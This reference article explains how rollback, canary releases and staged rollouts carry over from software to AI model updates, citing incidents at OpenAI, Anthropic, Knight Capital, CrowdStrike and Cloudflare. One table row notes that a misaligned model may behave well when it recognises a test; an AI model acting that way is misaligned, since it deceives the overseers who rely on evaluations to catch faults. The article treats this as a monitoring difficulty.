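# Software rollback practices applied to AI models

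## How software and AI models are updated

A rollback returns a live service to an earlier version, usually because the newer one has a fault. It is one of several practices software engineers use to limit the damage from a bad release. They first release the new version to a small share of users, watch measurements such as the error rate, and roll back if those get worse. Companies that run large language models, the systems that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use the same practices when they update a model. But developers train a model instead of writing it as code, which affects what they can later undo.

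### Release engineering

Release engineering covers all the steps between finished code and a running service: compiling the code into a program, testing it, packaging it and installing it on servers. At Google this is a separate job. Release engineers there work beside site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. Site reliability engineers care about releases because a majority of Google's incidents begin with a push of new code or new configuration, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on reliability.

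The chapter lists five principles. Builds should be reproducible, so that the same source code yields the same program whenever it is built. Building, testing and installing should be automated, because people make mistakes when they repeat this work by hand. The fifth principle is that each release should contain small, self-contained changes. A team that releases often includes fewer changes each time, which makes each release easier to roll back.

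Google follows the first principle strictly. According to *Release Engineering*, two people who build the same revision of a product on different machines expect identical results. The build tools are versioned too, so a project from last month will not use this month's compiler. To fix a program already in service, engineers return to the revision it was built from, add only the fix they want, and rebuild. The release system also archives a report of every change in each release, which gives anyone investigating a fault a complete list of changes that might have caused it. Installation takes from a few hours to several days, depending on how sensitive the system is, and often begins with a canary, a small part of the service that gets the change first.

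Teams set the pace of updates using a service level objective and an error budget. The objective is a target for a service's reliability, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and the error budget is 100% minus that target. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with a 99.9% objective and 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them, so a single outage that causes 1,500 errors uses up half the budget. This calculation assumes that the server can distinguish failed requests from successful ones. A web service usually can, from a status code or a delay, but a language model's bad answer arrives with the same status code as a good one.

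### The layers of an AI release

A person who types a question into ChatGPT or Claude reaches an assembly of parts, most of which the developer can change separately.

The bottom layer is the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output. Developers first set them by pre-training the model to predict text across an enormous collection of writing. Pre-training a large model is very expensive and usually takes weeks or months, so this layer changes least often. Developers can reverse a change of base model by sending users back to the older model, which is quick as long as that model is still running. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, when the company replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it let paying users keep the previous one for three months.

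Post-training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes its two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to prompts, the training system rates the responses, and the model's weights are adjusted to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether the response is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished model behaves. Post-training an existing model is much faster than training a new model from scratch. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in roughly the year after its launch. When OpenAI withdrew one of these updates in April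 2025, the rollback took about a day because engineers moved traffic gradually to keep the service stable.

The remaining layers can be updated without changing the weights. The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message. Because it is plain text, an operator can rewrite it within hours. In the same April episode, OpenAI changed the prompt late on a Sunday night, before it began rolling back the weights. Default settings are even faster to change. One example is reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works through a problem before it answers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the default is a single value that the product sends with each request, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

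Some products also have a router, a component that decides which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI was testing one that moved sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model. In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router chose a model separately for each message and that any switch was temporary. A router is ordinary software that a developer can adjust or turn off without changing any model. OpenAI did this in December 2025 for people on its free and cheapest plans. Until then, their questions had gone automatically to a slower reasoning model when the system predicted that this might help.

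Tools such as web search are also ordinary software, and so is memory, which carries facts about a user from one chat to the next. Each is updated on its own schedule, so an update can coincide with a change of model. On 5 May 2026, OpenAI began rolling out both a new default model and a memory system that drew more heavily on past chats. A subscriber who noticed different answers that week could not easily tell which change had caused them.

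The last layer is the serving software and the chips, which engineers change often, mostly for speed. In February 2026 OpenAI made two of its models about 40% faster for outside developers without changing the weights, according to its *Changelog*. Changes to this layer can still alter a model's outputs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that outputs can differ between types of chip, numbers of chips and sizes of batch (the group of requests that a chip processes together), even when the weights, prompts and software versions are identical and the model always chooses its most probable next word. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports a difference of as much as nine percentage points of accuracy on one small model. Bugs do more damage. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and in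 August and September 2025 three separate faults in routing, server configuration and a compiler degraded its answers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The compiler fault affected one model for almost two weeks.

Developers have published dates for several faults of this kind, including one in ChatGPT's thinking-time setting that appears in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

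| Layer | Fault | Began | Ended | Days | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A limit on answer length made Claude Code worse at coding | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 | Anthropic |
| Post-trained weights | GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | about 29 April 2025 | 5 | OpenAI |
| Serving software | Misconfigured servers corrupted output from Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 | InfoQ |
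| Session history | Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 | Anthropic |
| Default setting | ChatGPT's "Extended" thinking time lowered by accident | 10 January 2026 | 4 February 2026 | 25 | OpenAI |
| Default setting | Claude Code's reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 | Anthropic |

Six incidents are a small sample, and the companies chose which ones to describe. The two faulty defaults lasted longest, even though an engineer could have reversed them almost at once. The weights, which were the slowest of the items here to replace, were restored within a week. Most of the time evidently went on noticing the fault and deciding what to do about it. Anthropic says its staff at first had trouble telling complaints about Claude Code from normal user feedback, and that neither their own use of the product nor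 their tests initially reproduced the problems. With the effort setting, the company also tried making the choice more visible to users before it restored the old default.

### Snapshots and aliases

Outside developers who build products on a model choose it by name. The name may identify a snapshot, which is one fixed set of weights, or it may be an alias, which the provider points to a newer snapshot when there is one. Software uses aliases too. Google's package system lets engineers attach a label such as "canary" to one version of a program. When they move the label to a newer version, anyone who installs "canary" afterwards gets that version.

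OpenAI's "chat-latest" is a pointer of this sort and follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI announced a new snapshot behind it four times between early May and early August 2026. Each time, a program that calls "chat-latest" starts getting answers from a different model without any edit or error, which is why OpenAI recommends a specific model for serious use. Anthropic's *Models overview* gave the same advice in 2025, when Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release.

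A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or an alias. Among Anthropic's older models, "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" is a snapshot dated 29 September 2025, and "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the dates from the next generation on, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks like an alias but is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* corrects this as a common misunderstanding. It also states that the weights and configuration behind a snapshot's name stay fixed, but that the request router, the safety classifiers (filters that check text for harmful content) and the software that picks each word from the model's probabilities can all change, sometimes causing small differences in behaviour. A developer who stays on one snapshot therefore keeps the most important layer fixed but can't control these other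 parts.

### Where the software principles strain

It is hard to make small changes to a trained model. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments to its training process separately, then combines them into a single updated model. The company's early view of the GPT-4o update it withdrew was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have done harm together. A software team can remove one change, rebuild, and see whether the fault is gone. In a model, every part of post-training has acted on the same weights, so a single part cannot be removed afterwards. The developer has to repeat post-training without it, which produces another new model that needs its own tests.

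Automated testing carries over better, but it misses some problems. Before a release, OpenAI runs the candidate model through large sets of test questions. It also has experienced staff talk to the model, in sessions it calls "vibe checks", to catch what the automated tests miss. Anthropic tested its limit on answer length internally for several weeks and found no problems. One test showed a 3% drop only later, when engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

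Reproducible builds are the software practice that is hardest to apply to AI models. Training uses random numbers, for example to shuffle its data, and a second run matches the first only if it uses the same ones. Rounding can also make runs differ. Computers round after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds to 100 each time and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101. A graphics chip splits long sums among many processors, and the order in which it combines the pieces can vary. Training performs a huge number of these sums, and each step starts from the result of the previous one, so tiny differences can grow.

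*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reviews the dispute over how serious a problem variation between training runs is. Chen and colleagues reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly by recording the random choices of the first run and patching the operations that varied. The Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre, has argued that people overstate the problem and that careful engineering removes most of it. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, say that training can be repeatable on one platform and one release of the software, but they do not generally guarantee an exact match across different chips or versions. More recently, the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model bit-for-bit deterministic. Exact retraining is therefore possible, at least for a developer who has prepared for it before the first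 run, but it is a poor way to recover an old version because the second run costs about as much as the first.

A company can restore an earlier version of a model without retraining it, provided it kept the weights. The weights are stored as a file that can be copied exactly, whatever its size. At two bytes each, 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes, and the largest models need far more. OpenAI could return ChatGPT to the earlier GPT-4o because it still had those weights. A software team that loses a compiled program can usually rebuild it from the source code, but a company that deletes a model's weights has, for practical purposes, lost that version, even if it keeps the training data and all the training code.

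The weights file also doesn't include the system prompt, default settings or serving software. Restored weights will run with whatever versions of these are in place that day, unless the developer saved the earlier ones too. Google's engineers handle the equivalent problem by packaging a program's configuration files with the program and giving both the same label, so they can retrieve the matching pair later.

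## What a rollback is and what it requires

A rollback restores a known-good version, meaning an earlier one that the team judges safe to run again. This may be a program, a configuration file, a system prompt or a set of weights. The team doesn't have to write anything new or find the fault first. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) describes rollback as probably the most common "generic mitigation", an action that limits the damage from many kinds of failure before engineers understand them. Reversing a change is often faster than finding the cause, so rolling back first can shorten the harm to users.

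### Rollback and its neighbours

Rollback is easy to confuse with rolling forward, in which a team ships a new release that adds a small fix to the faulty one. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, advises against rolling forward for bugs that users can see. A developer who writes a fix while errors mount and managers wait is likely to make mistakes, and Google has often seen hurried fixes fail or make things worse. Even a fix that works moves the service further from a fully tested version. Google's teams therefore roll back first and investigate afterwards. The company treats "rollbacks are normal" as a principle, so that nobody sees a rollback as an attack on the team that made the release.

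A kill switch turns off one function and leaves everything else running. It is fast, but unlike a rollback to a known-good version, it may leave a combination that has never run before. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which filters and delivers web traffic for other companies, used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). They had used the switch many times, but never on a rule of this type. Code elsewhere in the system then failed because it needed a result from the skipped rule. The change reached every server within about a minute. For about 25 minutes, until engineers rolled back the change, the failure affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

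Developers also retire models on a schedule, even when nothing is wrong with them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The reason is cost, which rises roughly in line with the number of models a company serves. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Unlike a rollback, which takes a new version out of service, a retirement takes out an old one, and that may be the version a later rollback would need.

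Under the EU's AI Act, a recall is any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers (the people and organisations that use it in their work) have received it. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines recall separately from withdrawal, which stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Neither measure requires an earlier version to replace the system, so a recall can leave users without a system.

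Retraining replaces a faulty model with a newly trained one. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compared policies for prediction models whose accuracy falls as the world changes. In its framework, a rollback discards the newly trained model and restores its predecessor. This uses no training compute, so the study set its cost at a fifth of retraining's. When retraining cost no more than a single wrong prediction, removing the trial stage, and with it any chance of rollback, improved results on 11 of 13 data streams. At higher costs, a policy that included rollback beat periodic retraining, retraining after every detected change, and doing nothing, but only on four streams and within a limited range of costs on each. Rollback is therefore not always the better choice when retraining costs little. Pre-training a large language model again takes too long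 in an emergency, so its developer has to rely on rollback or another quick remedy.

### Five conditions

Whether a rollback works depends on five conditions. The list is this reference's own synthesis of engineering guidance and incident reports.

1. Someone notices the fault in time.
2. Engineers trace the fault to the change.
3. An earlier version still exists and can run.
4. That version is acceptable and fits its present surroundings.
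5. Going back ends the harm.

Someone must also have the authority to order the rollback, but that is a question about the organisation more than the technology.

Ordinary software can fail on any of the five. Gradual releases, for example, depend on noticing a fault before the next step. Brooker (2022) points out that this assumes problems become visible within a reasonable wait. Even bugs that appear at once can be hard to see. Hilton's example is a release that fails only for users with an apostrophe in their names. The service's overall error rate may barely move until most servers have the new version, so Hilton recommends tracking errors separately for each version.

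Engineers can roll back a change without knowing which line of code is wrong, but they need good reason to think the change is responsible. If a failing chip causes the errors, the old software will produce them too. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers resolved 15.2% of the serious ones by rolling back code or configuration. They improvised a remedy in 22.4%, and another 19.7% cleared up without intervention. The study counted the remedy that engineers used, not every remedy they tried, so the 15.2% is not a success rate for rollbacks. It also found that one symptom could have several causes. A faulty graphics chip can make a model produce gibberish, which a user could easily blame on a bad update.

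The earlier version must also be ready to run. Google describes a release process with no way to roll back, in which engineers have to find the defect, patch it and release the patch while the outage continues. Blue/green deployment is the other extreme. A team maintains two complete copies of a service and sends users to one of them, so a rollback only requires redirecting traffic, but this uses twice the resources.

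The rollback mechanism can also fail. Mace warns that far too many teams learn during an outage that the rollback they thought was safe is not. Hilton advises teams that have not rolled back for a few weeks to do so for practice, while the new version is healthy. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, describe a fault that can make a failed rollback look successful, because the log reads "rolled back" while the new version is still running. They deliberately caused 1,200 failures during releases. In 600 trials, the system followed the common cloud practice of leaving a half-finished release running until an operator deals with it, and the log matched the running version in only 200. In the other 600, the system wrote the log entry only after trying to restore the old version, and the log matched every time.

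Even a successful rollback may leave damage behind. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers. It reversed the update after 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and computers that came online later were safe. But some machines that already had the faulty file kept crashing before they could receive the good one, and their owners needed the workaround in CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024).

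### When the new version changes the data

An old version may be intact and still not work with the systems and data around it. At Amazon, the most common reason engineers cannot roll back is that the new version stores or sends data in a form the old one doesn't understand, according to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*.

Suppose a team switches a service's stored records from XML to JSON in a single release. During the rollout, updated servers write JSON records that the remaining servers cannot read. If the team then rolls back, none of its servers can read those records, even if neither version has a bug.

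Amazon's remedy is a two-phase release. The first phase, "Prepare", updates every server to read JSON but changes nothing else. The second, "Activate", makes the servers write it.

| Version | Formats it reads | Format it writes | Formats in storage once it has run |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, the original | XML | XML | XML |
| V2, Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | XML |
| V3, Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | XML and JSON |

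A version is safe to return to only if it can read everything in storage. The team can go back from V2 to V1, because V2 has written no JSON. It can also go back from V3 to V2, which reads both formats, but not from V3 to V1, which cannot read JSON. Amazon's engineers therefore wait between releasing V2 and V3, usually for a few days, until they are confident they will not need V1 again. They also check that every server has V2, because many release tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, and a server still running V1 would fail on its first JSON record. The software must still be able to read XML until the team has rewritten all the old records.

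Hilton recommends the same approach for a change to a database's schema, the layout of its tables. The team first releases a version that can handle both the old and new layouts but otherwise behaves exactly like the old version. It then changes the database, and after that it releases the features that use the change. If those features are faulty, the team can withdraw them without changing the database back.

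Incompatible changes can be hard to spot in the code. For example, two servers might signal each other every five seconds and close the connection if no signal arrives in that time. A release that lengthens the interval to ten seconds changes only one number, but servers on the old version will drop their connections to servers on the new one. Amazon therefore tests rollbacks as well as deployments. Engineers install the new version on about half of a test fleet, then on the rest, and then roll it back in the same steps, under realistic traffic. Earlier test environments had missed such problems. One had only a single server for each service, so the old and new versions never ran side by side.

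### Knight Capital

In August 2012, engineers at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, removed a new release during a failure and made the failure worse. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to trading venues to fill them. It contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, and Power Peg could no longer detect when to stop. Knight did not retest the function, and the defect did no harm while Power Peg was inactive.

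Knight then wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August 2012. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed. Installing in stages helped little because the programme that would use the flag had not started yet.

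On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then processed the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which sent out orders without stopping.

Knight's staff searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. According to the SEC (2013), Knight lost over $460 million and later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the agency's charges.

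The code that Knight restored was safe only while no order carried the flag. It had sat on the servers for years without causing trouble, so it could easily have passed for a known-good version. Orders still carried the flag after Knight removed the new code. Knight's staff had also not traced the fault to the one server that lacked the new code. Installing the code there would probably have stopped the runaway orders. Shutting down the router, SMARS, would certainly have stopped them, but Knight had no procedure for doing so when it malfunctioned. No rollback could have cancelled the trades already made.

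Rollback therefore works only under certain conditions in ordinary software too. Engineers can make it dependable, but they have to do much of the work before the release by keeping the old version ready, checking that it can read the new data and practising the rollback.

### Where models strain the conditions

Language models make several of these conditions harder to meet. In the Microsoft study, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Some of the gap is because the services were immature, with nearly half still in development or preview. But bad output, which doesn't show up in error counts, was the main symptom in 14.5% of the serious incidents.

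A model's surroundings are also harder to restore. According to *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes, must also match before old behaviour returns. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a recovery package that also records tool versions and the agent's memory format. Conditions outside the software can change as well. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested rollbacks of upgraded robot agents after changes such as sensor noise and delayed movements. The rollbacks succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, and the robots regained only part of their earlier performance.

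| Difference between models and code | Condition under strain |
|---|---|
| The same question can produce different answers | Noticing the fault; tracing it to the change |
| Users may give high ratings to faulty behaviour | Noticing the fault |
| Some harms appear only after weeks of use | Noticing the fault in time |
| A misaligned model may behave well when it recognises a test | Noticing the fault |
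| Prompts, tools and weights change on separate schedules | Tracing the fault; fitting the old version to its surroundings |
| Large models are expensive to keep running | Having an earlier version that can run |
| Users become attached to a version's personality | Having an earlier version that users accept |
| Answers can affect people, stored memories and other systems | Ending the harm by going back |

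## Canary releases and staged rollouts

A canary release is the usual way to find faults before they reach most users, so that engineers can roll back the new version. Engineers give the new version to a small part of the service for a limited time and compare it with a control group that stays on the old version. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners carried because poisonous gas overcame the birds before it overcame people. In a staged rollout, engineers repeat the check with growing shares of users until everyone has the new version.

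Testing before release is not enough, because a test environment never matches the live service exactly. Google expects some defects to get through even a good set of tests. Copying live traffic to a test system avoids exposing users to the new version, but only a canary shows how they respond to it.

### Running a canary

Engineers first divide users or requests between the old and new versions. If they do this at random, the two groups should differ only in the version they get, so a clear difference in results points to the new version. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the release automation tool Spinnaker, also recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version alongside the canary, with the same size and kind of traffic, and comparing the canary with that copy. Servers that have run for days have stored many recent results, so they can answer faster than a newly started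 server, regardless of version.

The canary and control groups can still affect each other. In an example from Google, a client's first request goes to the canary, and the canary's answer changes the client's second request, which goes to the control group. Chatbot requests routinely depend on earlier answers in this way, because the model receives those answers with each new message. Assigning each conversation to a single version avoids the problem. If the chatbot has a memory that carries facts between conversations, assigning each user to a single version is safer.

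The size and length of a canary depend on the service. It needs enough traffic to be representative, and it should include busy hours because some faults appear only under heavy load. A team that releases every day can't run a canary for a week. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, since overlapping changes make a fault hard to trace. Anthropic had this difficulty with Claude Code in spring 2026, when three faulty changes reached different slices of traffic on different dates and together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

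Next, the team picks its metrics. Google recommends ranking them by how well they reveal problems users would notice, and using no more than about a dozen. Error codes and response times are good choices for a web service. Processor use is a poor one because it can rise without affecting users. Every added metric can cause more false alarms, and engineers who see too many start to ignore the canary. The first, smallest stage should rely on the most obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages have more traffic, which allows subtler measurements.

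If the canary does about as well as the control group, the team expands the rollout to a larger share of users. If it does worse, the team pauses to investigate or rolls back.

Google's worked example is a small web service whose new version fails 20% of requests. If engineers send this version only 5% of the traffic as a canary, the overall failure rate is 20% of 5%, or 1%. The service handles 3 million requests in four weeks and has an error budget of 3,000 failures. A full release would use up that budget in under three and a half hours, while the canary would take almost three days.

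A small canary's failures can be hard to detect in the total error rate. If 20% of the canary's requests fail, the total error rate may be only 1%, which can pass for normal variation. Engineers will see the problem only if they track each version separately.

### Making the comparison fair

Some teams replace the old version everywhere and compare the service before and after the change, without a control group. Google considers this risky because time is one of the biggest causes of change in any metric. After a Monday release, for example, engineers may be comparing a working day with a weekend. A before/after test can reveal a fault sooner, since all the traffic goes to the new version, but every user is exposed to the fault until the team reverses the release.

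In a blue/green deployment, engineers normally install the new release on the idle second copy of the service and then switch all users to it, which leaves no control group during the test. A team can keep the old copy as a control group by running both copies together and moving traffic across slowly.

A metric should also cover a period no longer than the canary. Suppose a canary lasts 30 minutes and engineers judge it by errors per hour. The metric then includes the 30 minutes before the canary began, and errors from an unrelated problem in that time may cause the canary to fail.

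Engineers can also make a comparison unreliable by checking it too often. An ordinary significance test keeps its stated rate of false alarms only if they run it once. Developers at Netflix ran such tests repeatedly to try to catch faults early, and each extra check raised the chance of a false alarm. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how the company replaced these ordinary tests with sequential ones. Sequential tests keep the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often engineers check, so a canary can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

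In two reported cases, Netflix gave a new version of its app to randomly chosen users. In one, a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. In the other, videos took longer to begin, and the test detected the delay after about 65 seconds. The older tests would have needed half an hour or more. The new tests also compare the whole range of waiting times instead of the average, because an update can leave the average unchanged while making the longest waits much worse.

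### Google's Canary Analysis Service

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes CAS, a shared system that Google uses to evaluate hundreds of thousands of changes a day automatically. A release tool installs the change on part of a service and specifies which servers are the canary, which are the control group and what period CAS should examine. CAS fetches the measurements for both groups and runs a set of checks, such as whether the canary's crash rate is significantly higher than the control group's. It returns PASS or FAIL, and a single failed check is enough for a FAIL. It gives no confidence score, because each release tool would then need its own rule for what score was good enough.

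Google designed CAS to check whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control group, not whether the service is healthy. This makes CAS easy to apply widely, since nobody has to define health for every program at Google. If a network problem slows the canary and control groups equally, the canary passes, which is correct because the new version did not cause the slowdown.

Comparing a new version only with the current one cannot reveal a fault that both share. If the current model gives dangerous medical advice once in a thousand answers and its replacement does the same, the replacement passes. Small losses can also build up over many releases, a concern Lindon and colleagues report at Netflix. Ten updates that each make a service 4% slower leave it 48% slower, although each may have looked acceptable compared with the one before. Google recommends checking absolute targets too,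 such as the service level objective.

Relative tests are also unreliable when the normal value is close to zero, as it should be for serious misbehaviour by a model. An increase from one case to two doubles the count but may be due to chance.

CAS learns what is normal for each program from past releases. If engineers keep retrying a change that CAS has failed, it eventually classifies the faulty behaviour as normal. Engineers have also ignored a FAIL and released a broken version. Even so, Davidovič and Beyer estimate that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a formal review. They also report that such reviews are noticeably more common in groups that do not use it. That comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one, because the groups that adopted CAS may already have been more careful.

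### Widening the rollout

Each stage of a rollout can have a different purpose. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, found that teams at LinkedIn typically used four stages of about six days each and treated them alike. They recommend using the small early stages only to limit damage, and moving on as soon as the risk looks low.

Teams should measure the new version's effects at the 50% stage, where the comparison is most precise because the two groups are equal in size. If a share *q* of users gets the new version, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)). This is 4 at 50% and about 21 at 5%, so a test at 5% needs more than five times as much total traffic for the same precision. The 50% stage should last at least a week, because a one-day test overrepresents heavy users. Teams can then use short stages above 50% to check that the servers can handle the load. LinkedIn's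 teams sometimes keep about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month to see whether the effects last.

A short stage with many users can be safer than a long stage with few. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a change reduces revenue by 1%. Releasing it to 10% of users for two weeks loses as much revenue as 1.4 days at full release and still fails to detect the loss. Releasing it to 50% for two days loses as much as one day at full release and does detect it. This reasoning fits losses that a company can average out, such as revenue, but it is harder to accept for a chatbot fault that could seriously hurt a few people, because a 50% stage exposes half of all users to it.

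More traffic doesn't expose a fault if the faulty part of a release never runs. Willison (2025) quotes Google Cloud's account of a feature it released region by region from 29 May 2025. The faulty code would run only after a particular policy change, and none occurred during the rollout, so the release passed in every region. Similarly, a model that goes wrong only in very long conversations may pass a canary that contains few of them.

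### Random shares and selected users

Developers sometimes release a model to selected people. Like a random canary, this limits exposure, but it has a different purpose and produces different evidence.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists launch partners that include Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They were to use the model for defence, and Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available. Releasing the model to a random 1% of the public would have been a poor choice because it might have given access to the attackers Anthropic wanted to keep out.

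Selected users can give a developer detailed, expert reports. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. But security teams scanning code reveal little about how a model will treat a lonely teenager or a patient with a medical question. The first group also wasn't typical of the organisations that needed the model for security. When Anthropic added about 150 more partners, it said that industries such as power, water and healthcare "weren't well represented in our initial cohort". A good result with chosen partners therefore does not replace a random canary if the developer later opens the model to everyone.

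Many staged rollouts combine the two approaches. Cloudflare's software goes first to its employees, then to customers on its free plan, and then to growing shares of the rest. This order protects the customers who would lose most from an outage, but a fault that affects only large companies will appear late.

### What skipping the stages can cost

CrowdStrike's failure of July 2024 involved an update that was not released in stages. The company's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike released the program itself gradually, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the release of the data files that describe new methods of attack. Those files contained no code, and the company designed them to respond quickly to new threats.

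The 19 July file exposed an older mistake. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file format had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier files accepted any value in the last field, so the mismatch had no effect. The new file required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. Four earlier updates of this type had worked, and an automatic check had approved the new file because the check also assumed 21 values.

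Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Insurance Journal (2024) reported grounded flights, broadcasters off the air and customers without access to healthcare or banking. GeekWire described a workaround for machines that kept crashing after CrowdStrike withdrew the file, which was to start them in safe mode and delete it. About 99% of Falcon installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

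A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault, because machines crashed soon after they received the file. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected devices first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A crashed computer may not send an error report, so engineers would also have had to look for machines that had stopped reporting, much as Netflix looks for a drop in successful starts. CrowdStrike has since added canary tests and progressively wider releases, with a waiting period after each.

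Cloudflare had a similar failure 16 months later. Its network recognises automated visitors with a machine-learning model that depends on a data file, which the company refreshes every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, a database change more than doubled the number of entries in the file. This exceeded a fixed limit and caused the software that handles web traffic to fail across the network. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers first suspected an attack. Traffic largely recovered about three hours after the trouble began, once they had restored an earlier file.

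Cloudflare's software releases already had stages and automatic rollback, but its configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds. After this outage and another in December, the company began to release most configuration changes gradually too, according to Cloudflare (2026). AI developers can also be tempted to skip a staged rollout for a new system prompt or default setting, because it is quick to apply everywhere. After the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable.

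### How much traffic a canary needs

A canary can detect a fault only if the fault occurs often enough to stand out from chance. A common rule gives the number of requests needed in each of two equal groups:

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two versions' failure rates and *d* is the difference between them. The rule gives 80% power, so the canary will detect a real difference of size *d* four times out of five. It sets significance at 5%, so if the two versions do not differ, the canary will raise a false alarm one time in twenty.

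The number 16 comes from choosing 80% power and 5% significance. The measured difference between the groups varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To meet those two choices, *d* has to be about 2.8 times this standard deviation. Solving for *n* gives *n* ≈ 2 × 2.8² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², and 2 × 2.8² is about 15.7, which rounds up to 16.

If the old version of Google's faulty web service failed 0.1% of requests, the average failure rate of the two versions would be about 10% and the difference about 20 percentage points, so each group would need only about 40 requests. The canary would fail about eight of its requests, and the control group would probably fail none.

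Rare faults are much harder to detect. Suppose an update doubles the rate at which a model encourages users to do something dangerous, from 10 to 20 answers per 100,000. Under the rule, engineers need 240,000 answers per group and should expect about 24 bad answers from the old version and 48 from the new one.

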